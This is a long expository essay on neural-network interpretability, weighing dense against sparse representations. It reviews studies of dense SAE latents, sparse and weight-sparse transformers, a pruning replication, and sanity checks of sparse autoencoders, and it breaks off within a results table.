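A similar mechanism helps to explain other tasks, which is encouraging. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its base-ten addition circuit for questions such as which month is six months after August.

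In a curved representation such as the helix, a steadily increasing quantity traces a curve through activation space instead of following a single direction. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes another in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines at the right place, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. This count follows a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with the maximum line length, which gives the space remaining.

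A sparse dictionary represents the same count with a set of latents, each active over its own range of lengths. These latents are easy to label, but the labels do not explain the comparison, because the rotation acts on the whole curve at once.

### Latents that fire too often

Arithmetic is an easy case, because researchers know the right answers and can guess which structures to look for. SAEs allow a test on ordinary text, since some of their latents are dense even though training encourages sparsity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. At layer 25, near the output, an SAE with about 16,000 latents has roughly a hundred of these. They are less than 1% of the SAE's latents, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

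Researchers had suspected that dense latents might be a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this by zeroing out the part of the activations that lies in the subspace spanned by the dense latents, then training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE still learned many dense latents. They got the same result with a dictionary twice as large.

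This rules out the idea that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data, but it doesn't prove that each dense latent is a feature of the model. If many sparse features shared these directions, an SAE might represent them with a few dense latents, and removing the directions would eliminate those latents too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

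Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. These pairs occur because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. The two latents together describe a single variable, which may be active even more often than either of them.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could identify into six classes.

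| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context | Which topic in the current text is active | Steering the model's output |
| Entropy | How spread out the model's predictions are | Effect of removing the latent's direction |
| Initial letter | Next tokens that begin with a particular letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
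| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | The type of word predicts when the latent fires |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Close alignment with that direction, but no clear meaning |

We would expect a model to represent some of these things densely. For instance, it always has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict when the full stop will come.

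The entropy latents have the clearest causal explanation. They lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Just before the prediction, the model rescales its whole activation vector to a standard size, so a large component in these directions shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of entropy latents, the predictions became more concentrated. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. The function of these latents is easy to describe, even though they are constantly in use.

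The context latents are harder to describe because their meaning seems to change between texts. In one text, a pair of them separated facts about a casino from passages about finding a buyer. In another, the same pair separated health care from a press conference.

To test whether these latents affect the output, Sun and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a text and pushed its activations towards one latent or the other as it wrote a continuation. A second language model then judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For two of the pairs, 77% and 82% of the changes in verdict were in the intended direction. Among the most responsive pairs, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its example passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

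A context latent may therefore work rather like a pronoun, whose meaning is clear only within a particular text. If so, no fixed label could describe it, and an analyst comparing examples from different texts would probably call it polysemantic. The latents could also track some general property that Sun and colleagues did not recognise, as they acknowledge.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents. One obstacle may be that the SAE's dense latents don't align with the model's own variables. These latents are so often active together that the SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well from mixtures of those variables.

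### Neurons that mix variables

Neuroscientists face a similar problem because many neurons respond to combinations of task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and his colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. Many individual neurons were hard to label, but a linear classifier could decode the task variables from the population's activity. It could still decode a variable after the researchers had removed that variable's average effect on each neuron.

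The mixing appears to be useful. In the compositional code for coloured shapes, for example, extra neurons that respond to combinations of colour and shape would let a weighted sum select only the black circles and white triangles. In the monkeys, a linear readout could make many distinctions when the animals performed the task correctly, and fewer when they made mistakes.

Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma showed in a 2015 theoretical study that when neurons mix their responses to several objects, the individual objects can become much harder to recover. The added difficulty grows with the number of objects.

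Both studies measured how well a decoder can read variables that the researchers chose beforehand. They show that information can be read from a population of neurons even when the individual neurons have no clear meaning, but a successful readout does not show what the brain does with that information.

### A few variables or thousands?

Defenders of sparsity can point out that the successes with dense codes involve a few variables that are nearly always relevant and have a structure researchers could guess. Modular addition takes ten coordinates, and the helix takes nine. A language model also has to represent thousands of unrelated things, such as casinos and Portuguese, most of which are irrelevant to any given sentence.

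No layer of ordinary width could represent all of these densely. If half of the 25,000 features in the GPT-2 example were active at once, the interference would be about four times as large as the signal, even if the errors had random signs. A ReLU would not solve the problem because, as Shi and colleagues explain, it suppresses only rare, small interference.

If a layer has many more features than dimensions, most of the features have to be sparse. This limits how many dense variables the layer can hold, but it does not make those variables harder to interpret. A few variables that are always active could also affect a model's behaviour more than any one of the thousands that are rarely active.

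The objection that researchers already knew the structure they were looking for is harder to answer. Nanda and colleagues studied a cyclic task, which waves describe naturally. Nguyen relied on the algebra of multiplication, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. Nobody had comparable knowledge about the dense latents in Gemma, and most of them remain unexplained. Interpretation doesn't require sparsity, but an analyst can search for a sparse code without knowing the task.

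A search for sparse features can also miss structure. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, ask how a network could store an ordered pair, such as who did what to whom. Simply adding the vectors **x** and **y** for the two items would lose their order. The network could instead store

**r** = A**x** + B**y**,

where A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose **x** and **y** are each a sparse sum of directions from the same set of 1,000. A sparse dictionary for **r** would then have about 2,000 entries, two for every concept, and nothing in it would link the two. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

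The problem would be worse for larger structures. A network could store a tree by applying one matrix for each left branch and another for each right branch. If the tree had eight leaves, each three branches from the root, the dictionary would need 8,000 entries for the leaves alone. Describing the scheme itself would require only the original 1,000 directions and two matrices. Whether trained networks use such schemes is an open question, but if they do, a sparse dictionary could be accurate but much longer than necessary.

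### Is smoothness what matters?

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, propose that how easily a code can be interpreted depends on how smooth it is. In a smooth code, small changes to the input produce small changes in the activations.

Their argument begins with dropout, a training method that adds noise by randomly switching off some of the neurons. This erases whole features if each has its own neuron, but if several neurons share each feature, the remaining ones can make up for the loss. A network may therefore develop polysemantic neurons because they make it more robust, even if it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

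To measure smoothness, Marshall and Kirchner rank the principal components of a layer's activations by variance. The variance of the *i*th component often falls roughly as *i*<sup>α</sup>, where α is negative. If α is below −1, the total variance stays finite however many components there are. With α = −2, for example, the total stays below 1.65 times the variance of the first component. With α = −0.7, the total keeps growing as components are added, reaching 24 times the variance of the first component at a thousand components and 208 times at a million. Marshall and Kirchner treat −1 as the boundary between smooth and jagged codes. The visual cortex of mice and macaques falls on the smooth side, and the zebrafish brain, at about −0.7, falls on the jagged side.

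In Marshall and Kirchner's image networks, more dropout generally made the variance fall more steeply, and random directions in the activations then captured more of the input. GPT-2 XL, a language model, had a jagged code at every depth. When they had another language model explain random combinations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, the explanations worked well in the layers where explanations of single neurons worked badly.

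It is plausible that robustness encourages dense codes. The measure also has an advantage over a count of active units, because rotating the axes does not change it. But it therefore has the same value for a sparse code and for a rotated copy in which every neuron is polysemantic. People find sparse codes much easier to label, so the measure misses something that matters for interpretation.

The link between the measure and smoothness also has a gap. Marshall and Kirchner define smoothness by how far the activations move between successive frames of a film of a moving dot, but in deriving their formula they replace this distance with the overall size of the activations. Shuffling the frames would leave the variances unchanged but make the path through activation space much more jagged.

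Modular addition illustrates the problem. Consecutive numbers are 134 degrees apart on the circle with *k* = 42, and at least 44 degrees apart on all five circles. The code is therefore jagged with respect to the numbers it represents. Yet about twelve components contain nearly all the variance in the embedding, so the variances drop abruptly, as in what Marshall and Kirchner call a highly redundant code. The jumps are large but perfectly regular, so the code has a short description.

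Marshall and Kirchner also argue that an efficient code can be practically impossible to decode. They imagine a network that computes the remainder of *g*<sup>*x*</sup> after division by a large prime. Nobody knows a fast way to recover *x* from the result. But an analyst could describe the computation in one line, so this example concerns the difficulty of recovering an input rather than explaining a network.

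Testing the proposal requires comparing codes that are equally dense but differ in smoothness. Marshall and Kirchner instead varied dropout, which changes both how the network distributes information across neurons and how smooth its code is.

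## Does training a network to be sparse make it easier to interpret?

Researchers have tested the effect of sparsity more directly by training similar networks with different limits on the number of active neurons or the number of connections. The sparser networks generally had neurons that were easier to label or had smaller circuits, but they took much more compute to train or needed many more neurons. It is less certain that the small circuits show how the full networks work.

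### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues trained has five layers. Each contains attention heads and a block of neurons that computes

V<sub>out</sub> TopK(ReLU(V<sub>in</sub> **x**)).

Each row of V<sub>in</sub> determines when one neuron fires, and the matching column of V<sub>out</sub> is the vector the neuron adds to the output. The sparse layer has the same form as a transcoder with *K* active units at each token, but it is part of the model, so its units certainly belong to the network.

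Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. All the models saw the same data in the same order and started from the same random seed. They covered every combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with a limit of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons or no limit. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with 8 active.

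They compared models by AutoInterp score, which measures how well a short description predicts when a neuron fires. For each of 100 random neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated the neuron most. Using only this description, it then tried to identify which ten of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Random guessing would get half of them right.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
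|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The sparse model scores 0.261 higher than the dense model of equal loss. Extra width alone accounts for 0.062, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. The intervals are far enough apart that the choice of neurons is unlikely to explain the result, although each score comes from a single training run.

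The test may be harder for neurons that fire often. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations may not cover its many weaker ones, even if they all track one variable. For example, a neuron that measured the distance from the start of a sentence could get a low score despite having a single simple meaning. The scores are good evidence that sparse neurons are easier to label, but a low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

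Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a recognisable pattern for each. One fires on planning verbs, another on loud noises, a third on the moral at the end of a story, and a fourth on the colon or dash just before a surprising object is revealed. These patterns are typical of children's stories. The researchers acknowledge that a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so the result may not extend to such features.

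### The price in width

The losses of the 35 models roughly follow the formula

loss = 1.696 *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>,

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

The full move from a dense layer to a sparse one carries a larger penalty. The sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the 1,024 in the dense model with the same loss. If we count all 8,192 neurons as active in a dense model of equal width, the formula predicts a loss about 10% lower than the sparse model's.

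The gate also saves little computation, because the layer has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can pick the largest eight. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts methods could make the layer wider with little extra computation, but their model does not use them.

### Circuits for single predictions

Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. To find a circuit for this prediction, Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it. They used two measures:

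faithfulness = probability with only the circuit's neurons / probability in the full model

completeness = probability without the circuit's neurons / probability in the full model.

A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20, where a perfect circuit would score 1 and 0. Removing 11 random neurons instead of the circuit left the probability almost unchanged.

Some of the circuit's early neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", and others to hunger or to a named character. Later neurons promote verbs in general and "eat" in particular. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This supports their label for the neuron, but doesn't show that the circuit computes an AND of hunger and searching, which would require testing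 each condition with and without the other.

The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median size was 12 neurons. But a circuit can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. For a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the mirror, three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction "mirror". Removing them still leaves the word with 90% of its original probability, so the model evidently has other ways to predict it.

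Limiting the number of active neurons makes it easier to find the ones that contribute to a prediction. With eight active neurons per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons. The rest are inactive and cannot contribute to the prediction.

The circuits are also less complete descriptions than their sizes suggest, because the researchers left all 40 attention heads in place. They did not report circuit sizes for the dense models, so these results don't show how much sparse training reduced circuit size. In ordinary language models, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Circuits of ordinary neurons can evidently be fairly small without sparse training, although the two studies' models, tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

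### Compressing a sparse layer

Researchers can also use the Sparse Transformer to study how polysemantic neurons can form. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same outputs as the 8,192 neurons in its middle layer. The dense layer's squared error, normalised by the size of the outputs, was about 8%.

They then recorded how strongly each dense neuron fired when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. This is close to what simple counting gives, since linking each of the 8,192 sparse neurons to 20 dense neurons would link each dense neuron to about 160 sparse ones.

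One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". An analyst who saw only this neuron's strongest activations would struggle to explain why it combined these patterns.

The dense weights partly reflect this mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons, giving more importance to those that contributed more to a given dense neuron. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A cosine of 0.60 means the average accounts for about 36% of the squared length of the dense neuron's weight vector, so most of it remains unexplained.

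Sparse neurons that often fired together also had more similar sets of dense neurons. Part of this similarity is automatic, because two sparse neurons that fire on the same inputs are paired with the same dense activations.

The experiment shows what happens when a dense layer has to imitate a larger sparse one. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that ordinary networks do something like this, but the experiment doesn't test that conjecture because its setup guarantees the imitation. An ordinary network has no sparse teacher, and its neurons could be polysemantic for other reasons, such as robustness to noise.

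Because the sparse neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also use the model to test whether SAEs and transcoders recover them.

### Features hidden in small activations

An earlier attempt to make neurons more interpretable shows how a limit on activity can mislead an analyst. In 2022 Anthropic replaced the usual activation function of its language models with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU. The formula, as the LessWrong summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* gives it, is

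SoLU(**x**) = **x** × softmax(**x**).

The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons, giving disproportionately larger shares to larger inputs, and each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share. If three neurons have inputs of 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so their outputs are 2.53, 0.11 and 0. If all three have an input of 1, each output is 0.33. The function therefore favours a few strongly active neurons over many weakly active ones.

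In randomised, blinded tests, people found a recognisable meaning for substantially more neurons in the SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and the SoLU models performed about as well. But *Softmax Linear Units* also reports evidence that using SoLU may have made some features easier to interpret by "hiding" others, making those even harder to find.

A SoLU network could represent some features in small activations. SoLU shrinks these activations but doesn't set them to zero, so later weights can still add up many of them. An analyst who looks only at each neuron's strongest activations would miss those features.

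The TopK gate in the Sparse Transformer prevents this in the neurons by setting their small activations to exactly zero. The attention heads and the 256 numbers that pass between layers have no such limit, so features could still overlap there. A better AutoInterp score for the neurons therefore does not prove that the whole model has become easier to interpret.

### A sparse bottleneck with fixed directions

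In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), the ParityTransformer gives each block of neurons only a sparse code as input. Before each block, it selects a small number of directions from a large dictionary and passes on only those directions and their strengths.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the dictionary. Learning one for every layer would take a lot of memory, so Mack and colleagues generate most of the directions by a fixed rule. Each feature has a binary number. To find one coordinate of the feature's direction, the model counts the 1s in a fixed selection of that number's digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd, and all coordinates have the same magnitude.

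For example, suppose one coordinate uses the first and last digits and another uses only the last. For feature 101, the counts of ones are two and one, so the signs are plus and minus. For feature 100, the counts are one and zero, so the signs are minus and plus. If the digits for each coordinate are chosen well, any two directions in a layer of width 1,024 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most about 0.06.

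The directions have no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will yield interpretable features when used as a sparse bottleneck, because the rest of the network learns what to store in each direction. However, positive and negative activations along the same direction usually represented unrelated things, so the researchers counted them as two features.

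They compared these features, which are built into the model, with those of SAEs fitted afterwards to dense models of similar loss, so both codes were sparse. On AutoInterp, the built-in features scored 0.796, below the 0.859 and 0.891 of two kinds of SAE. The built-in features did slightly better when a probe could use only a few features to detect a concept. They also showed less absorption, where a latent for a general property doesn't fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead.

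The built-in features gave better control over the model than SAE features did. Mack and colleagues tried to change the model's answers by editing as few features as possible, on tasks such as choosing the pronoun that fits a name. The built-in features required fewer edits on all three tasks, though the advantage was smaller on one that depends heavily on attention. The SAE features did better on AutoInterp, so the features that are easiest to label are not always the most useful for changing what a model does.

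To match the loss of a dense model, a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights needed 6.7 times as much text and about 1.2 times as long per token, so training took roughly 8 times as long. For a model with about 200 million weights, training took roughly 14 times as long. The bottleneck also doesn't apply to the attention heads, which can still use the full, dense activations. Mack and colleagues tried putting a bottleneck before attention as well, but found the results less interpretable.

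### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections in models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

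The models also had a milder limit on activations, which left about a quarter of them nonzero wherever it applied. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped but too much was harmful. Sparser weights also pushed more of the final layer's activations close to zero, with a few large ones. These experiments therefore don't completely separate weight sparsity from activation sparsity.

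To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes through the whole model. The algorithm fixed the nodes outside this set at their average activations.

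### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark, single or double, has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two stages.

First, two neurons near the start of the model each produce a signal at the opening quotation mark. One signal is positive for both single and double marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

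Then an attention head copies the second signal, which gives the type of mark, to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies more from the positions that match best. Here the key is the "any mark" signal and the query is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark.

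The first signal amounts to an OR of two tokens, and the second represents a binary variable. This comes close to a logic-like computation, but the attention head also performs a lookup. Expressing that lookup with AND, OR and NOT would require writing it out for every position.

The main components of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so Gao and colleagues hope that an analyst could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. When they checked the nodes on ordinary code, some kept the same meaning and others did not. One that kept its meaning is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere.

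### A sparse circuit that calculates an average

Another task requires the model to close a list with one bracket or a nested list with two. Each opening bracket produces a signal, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, but two among 60 tokens give only 0.03. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake, even before pruning. They also made the model treat a flat list as nested by adding an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it.

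These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit is, because the explanation predicts surprising failures on the tested inputs. They also show that a model with very few connections can compute something other than logic. Its final decision is a yes or no, but that decision depends on the exact value of an average.

To see how often circuits rely on such sizes, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many, but not all, circuits still worked. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, circuits from larger models usually tolerated the change better. But among models with the same total number of weights, circuits usually tolerated it better when more of the weights were nonzero. The results were noisy, but they don't support the idea that sparser weights make a circuit's signals more like on-off variables.

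This circuit was also harder to trace than the one for quotation marks. The simplified version uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Gao and colleagues compared dense and sparse models with the same overall loss. At every level of accuracy they required, the circuits they found in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

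The 16-fold difference in size is based on counting connections, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons feed into ten others, a dense model will normally have 100 nonzero connections between them, while a sparse model might have only a few. The difference is useful because an analyst has fewer connections to explain in the sparse model, but it doesn't mean that a dense model needs 16 times as many neurons for the same task.

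When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But they could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers.

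They do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they compute their answers in the same way.

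OpenAI also notes that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained. The circuits cover a small set of tasks that researchers chose for their simplicity, and the detailed explanations cover only three of them.

### Can pruning create a circuit?

A researcher who repeated the experiment in February 2026 found a serious problem with the pruning. The replication used models trained on simple stories. Its three language tasks were matching a pronoun to a name, working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

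The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The researcher counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted connections, so the advantage of sparse models does not depend entirely on how circuit size is measured.

But pruning could also find a circuit for a task that the model had never learned. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, although neither word makes sense in the sentences. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right, while the circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore not proof that the full model performs it, let alone in the same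 way.

Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, while the same node in the full model was positive for male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In a third case, an attention head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned model. This still worked because the pruned model's remaining signals were strong only at the name.

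The clearest failures came from the task with two people. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by picking the one that didn't match the second person's gender. This rule fails when both people have the same gender. The full model answered 81% of those cases correctly, so it must have used a better method. Of 100 pruning runs from different starting points, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original examples, but many of these circuits got almost every same-gender case wrong.

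One reason may be that a transformer rescales its activations before it makes a prediction. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the rest, and a few nodes with weak effects can then determine the answer. When the researcher kept the rescaling the same as in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Keeping it the same improved the results on same-gender cases for a larger model but made them worse for a smaller one, so it did not solve the problem.

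The replication also differed from the original in how it removed nodes. The researcher set them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using averages might have given more faithful ones, though the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. We therefore can't infer from the replication's failures how many of the original circuits are wrong. But both methods favor small circuits that get the right answers on a limited set of examples, so the same risk applies to both.

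The researcher concluded that the pruning method was at fault and that the results reveal little about sparse training itself. I agree that the two are separate questions, but the main evidence that sparse training helps is that pruning finds smaller circuits in sparse models. Someone still has to check whether this holds when the pruning uses a stricter test, such as removing many different combinations of nodes.

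### Evidence that does not depend on pruning

This criticism applies less to the errors on long nested lists, because they occurred in the full model. Individual neurons can also provide evidence without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one neuron whose highest inputs come from verbs of speech, such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and whose lowest inputs come mostly from "is" and "are".

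The neuron's activation function turns strongly negative inputs into values close to zero. The next part of the model therefore receives a strong signal for verbs of speech and almost nothing for "is" or "are", so the neuron is easier to describe than its inputs alone would suggest. But the examples come from the extremes of the neuron's range, so they do not rule out other meanings at moderate activity.

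## Are the sparse features that analysts extract the network's own?

Most networks have no limit on how many units can be active, so analysts who want a sparse code usually fit an SAE to the activations after training. The standard SAE minimises the average over many inputs of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ |*z*<sub>*j*</sub>|,

where **x** is the layer's activation vector, **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction of it, *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the strength of latent *j*, and λ sets the price of activity. The formula does not mention the layers that come next. Two networks with the same activations at this layer would get the same SAE, even if they went on to use those activations in completely different ways.

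An SAE's sparsity penalty can favor features that the network doesn't compute with, as the circles in modular addition show. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the network adds them using their cosines and sines. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs four of them to represent these two coordinates. The penalty for a number at angle θ is then |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27. The SAE could instead give each number its own latent, pointing straight at that number. The reconstruction would still be exact, but only one latent would be active at a time, so the penalty would be 1. (This assumes that all directions have length 1, since an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening them.) These 113 latents would be easy to label and would score better on the SAE's objective than the four, even though the network does its addition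 with the cosines and sines.

### The case for extracted features

Early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE latents scored better on automated interpretability tests than directions found by other methods. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) found that SAE latents from a one-layer transformer were much easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons. Researchers later trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

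Interventions are stronger evidence than labels. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders whose latents can contribute to several layers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found latents for Texas active between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with those for another state made the model name that state's capital. This would be hard to explain if the latents had nothing to do with the model's computation.

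Still, a good label or a successful intervention is convincing only if a meaningless dictionary would do worse. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing either the network or the SAE.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training.

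They also included a control that should have no interpretable latents. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the word "small" had unrelated vectors in different sentences.

A language model described each latent and then had to distinguish passages with the correct tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong ones highlighted. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The smallest model's result fits the finding by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

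The examples suggest why a random network can score well. One latent from an untrained network fires on the word "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "Fest". A random network still gives a token a similar vector each time it appears, and an SAE can find that vector. The description "fires on the word 'papers'" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

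A short calculation shows how features of the input can survive random weights. Suppose a layer's input is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. If the layer multiplies **x** by a random matrix W, the output is

W**x** = (WD)**z**.

This is the same sparse list with different directions, so an SAE could recover the list from the output. A random network with a ReLU may also make the data look sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser codes than they needed for the inputs.

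Defenders of SAEs can reply that the test is too crude to detect what training adds. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, while latents in the randomised models kept firing on one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored highly. In earlier work on chess, Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

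The comparison shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned features, because single-token latents are enough to produce one. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say so.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network intact and restricted the SAE instead. They used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where each vector has 2,304 numbers, and trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

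- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, where training can change only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

The researchers measured how much of the variance in the activations each SAE explained, and how well a probe could detect a concept, such as a text's language, from one latent or from five. They also tested whether they could edit facts using the latents. For example, they transferred some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving everything else alone.

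| SAE with about 160 active latents | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
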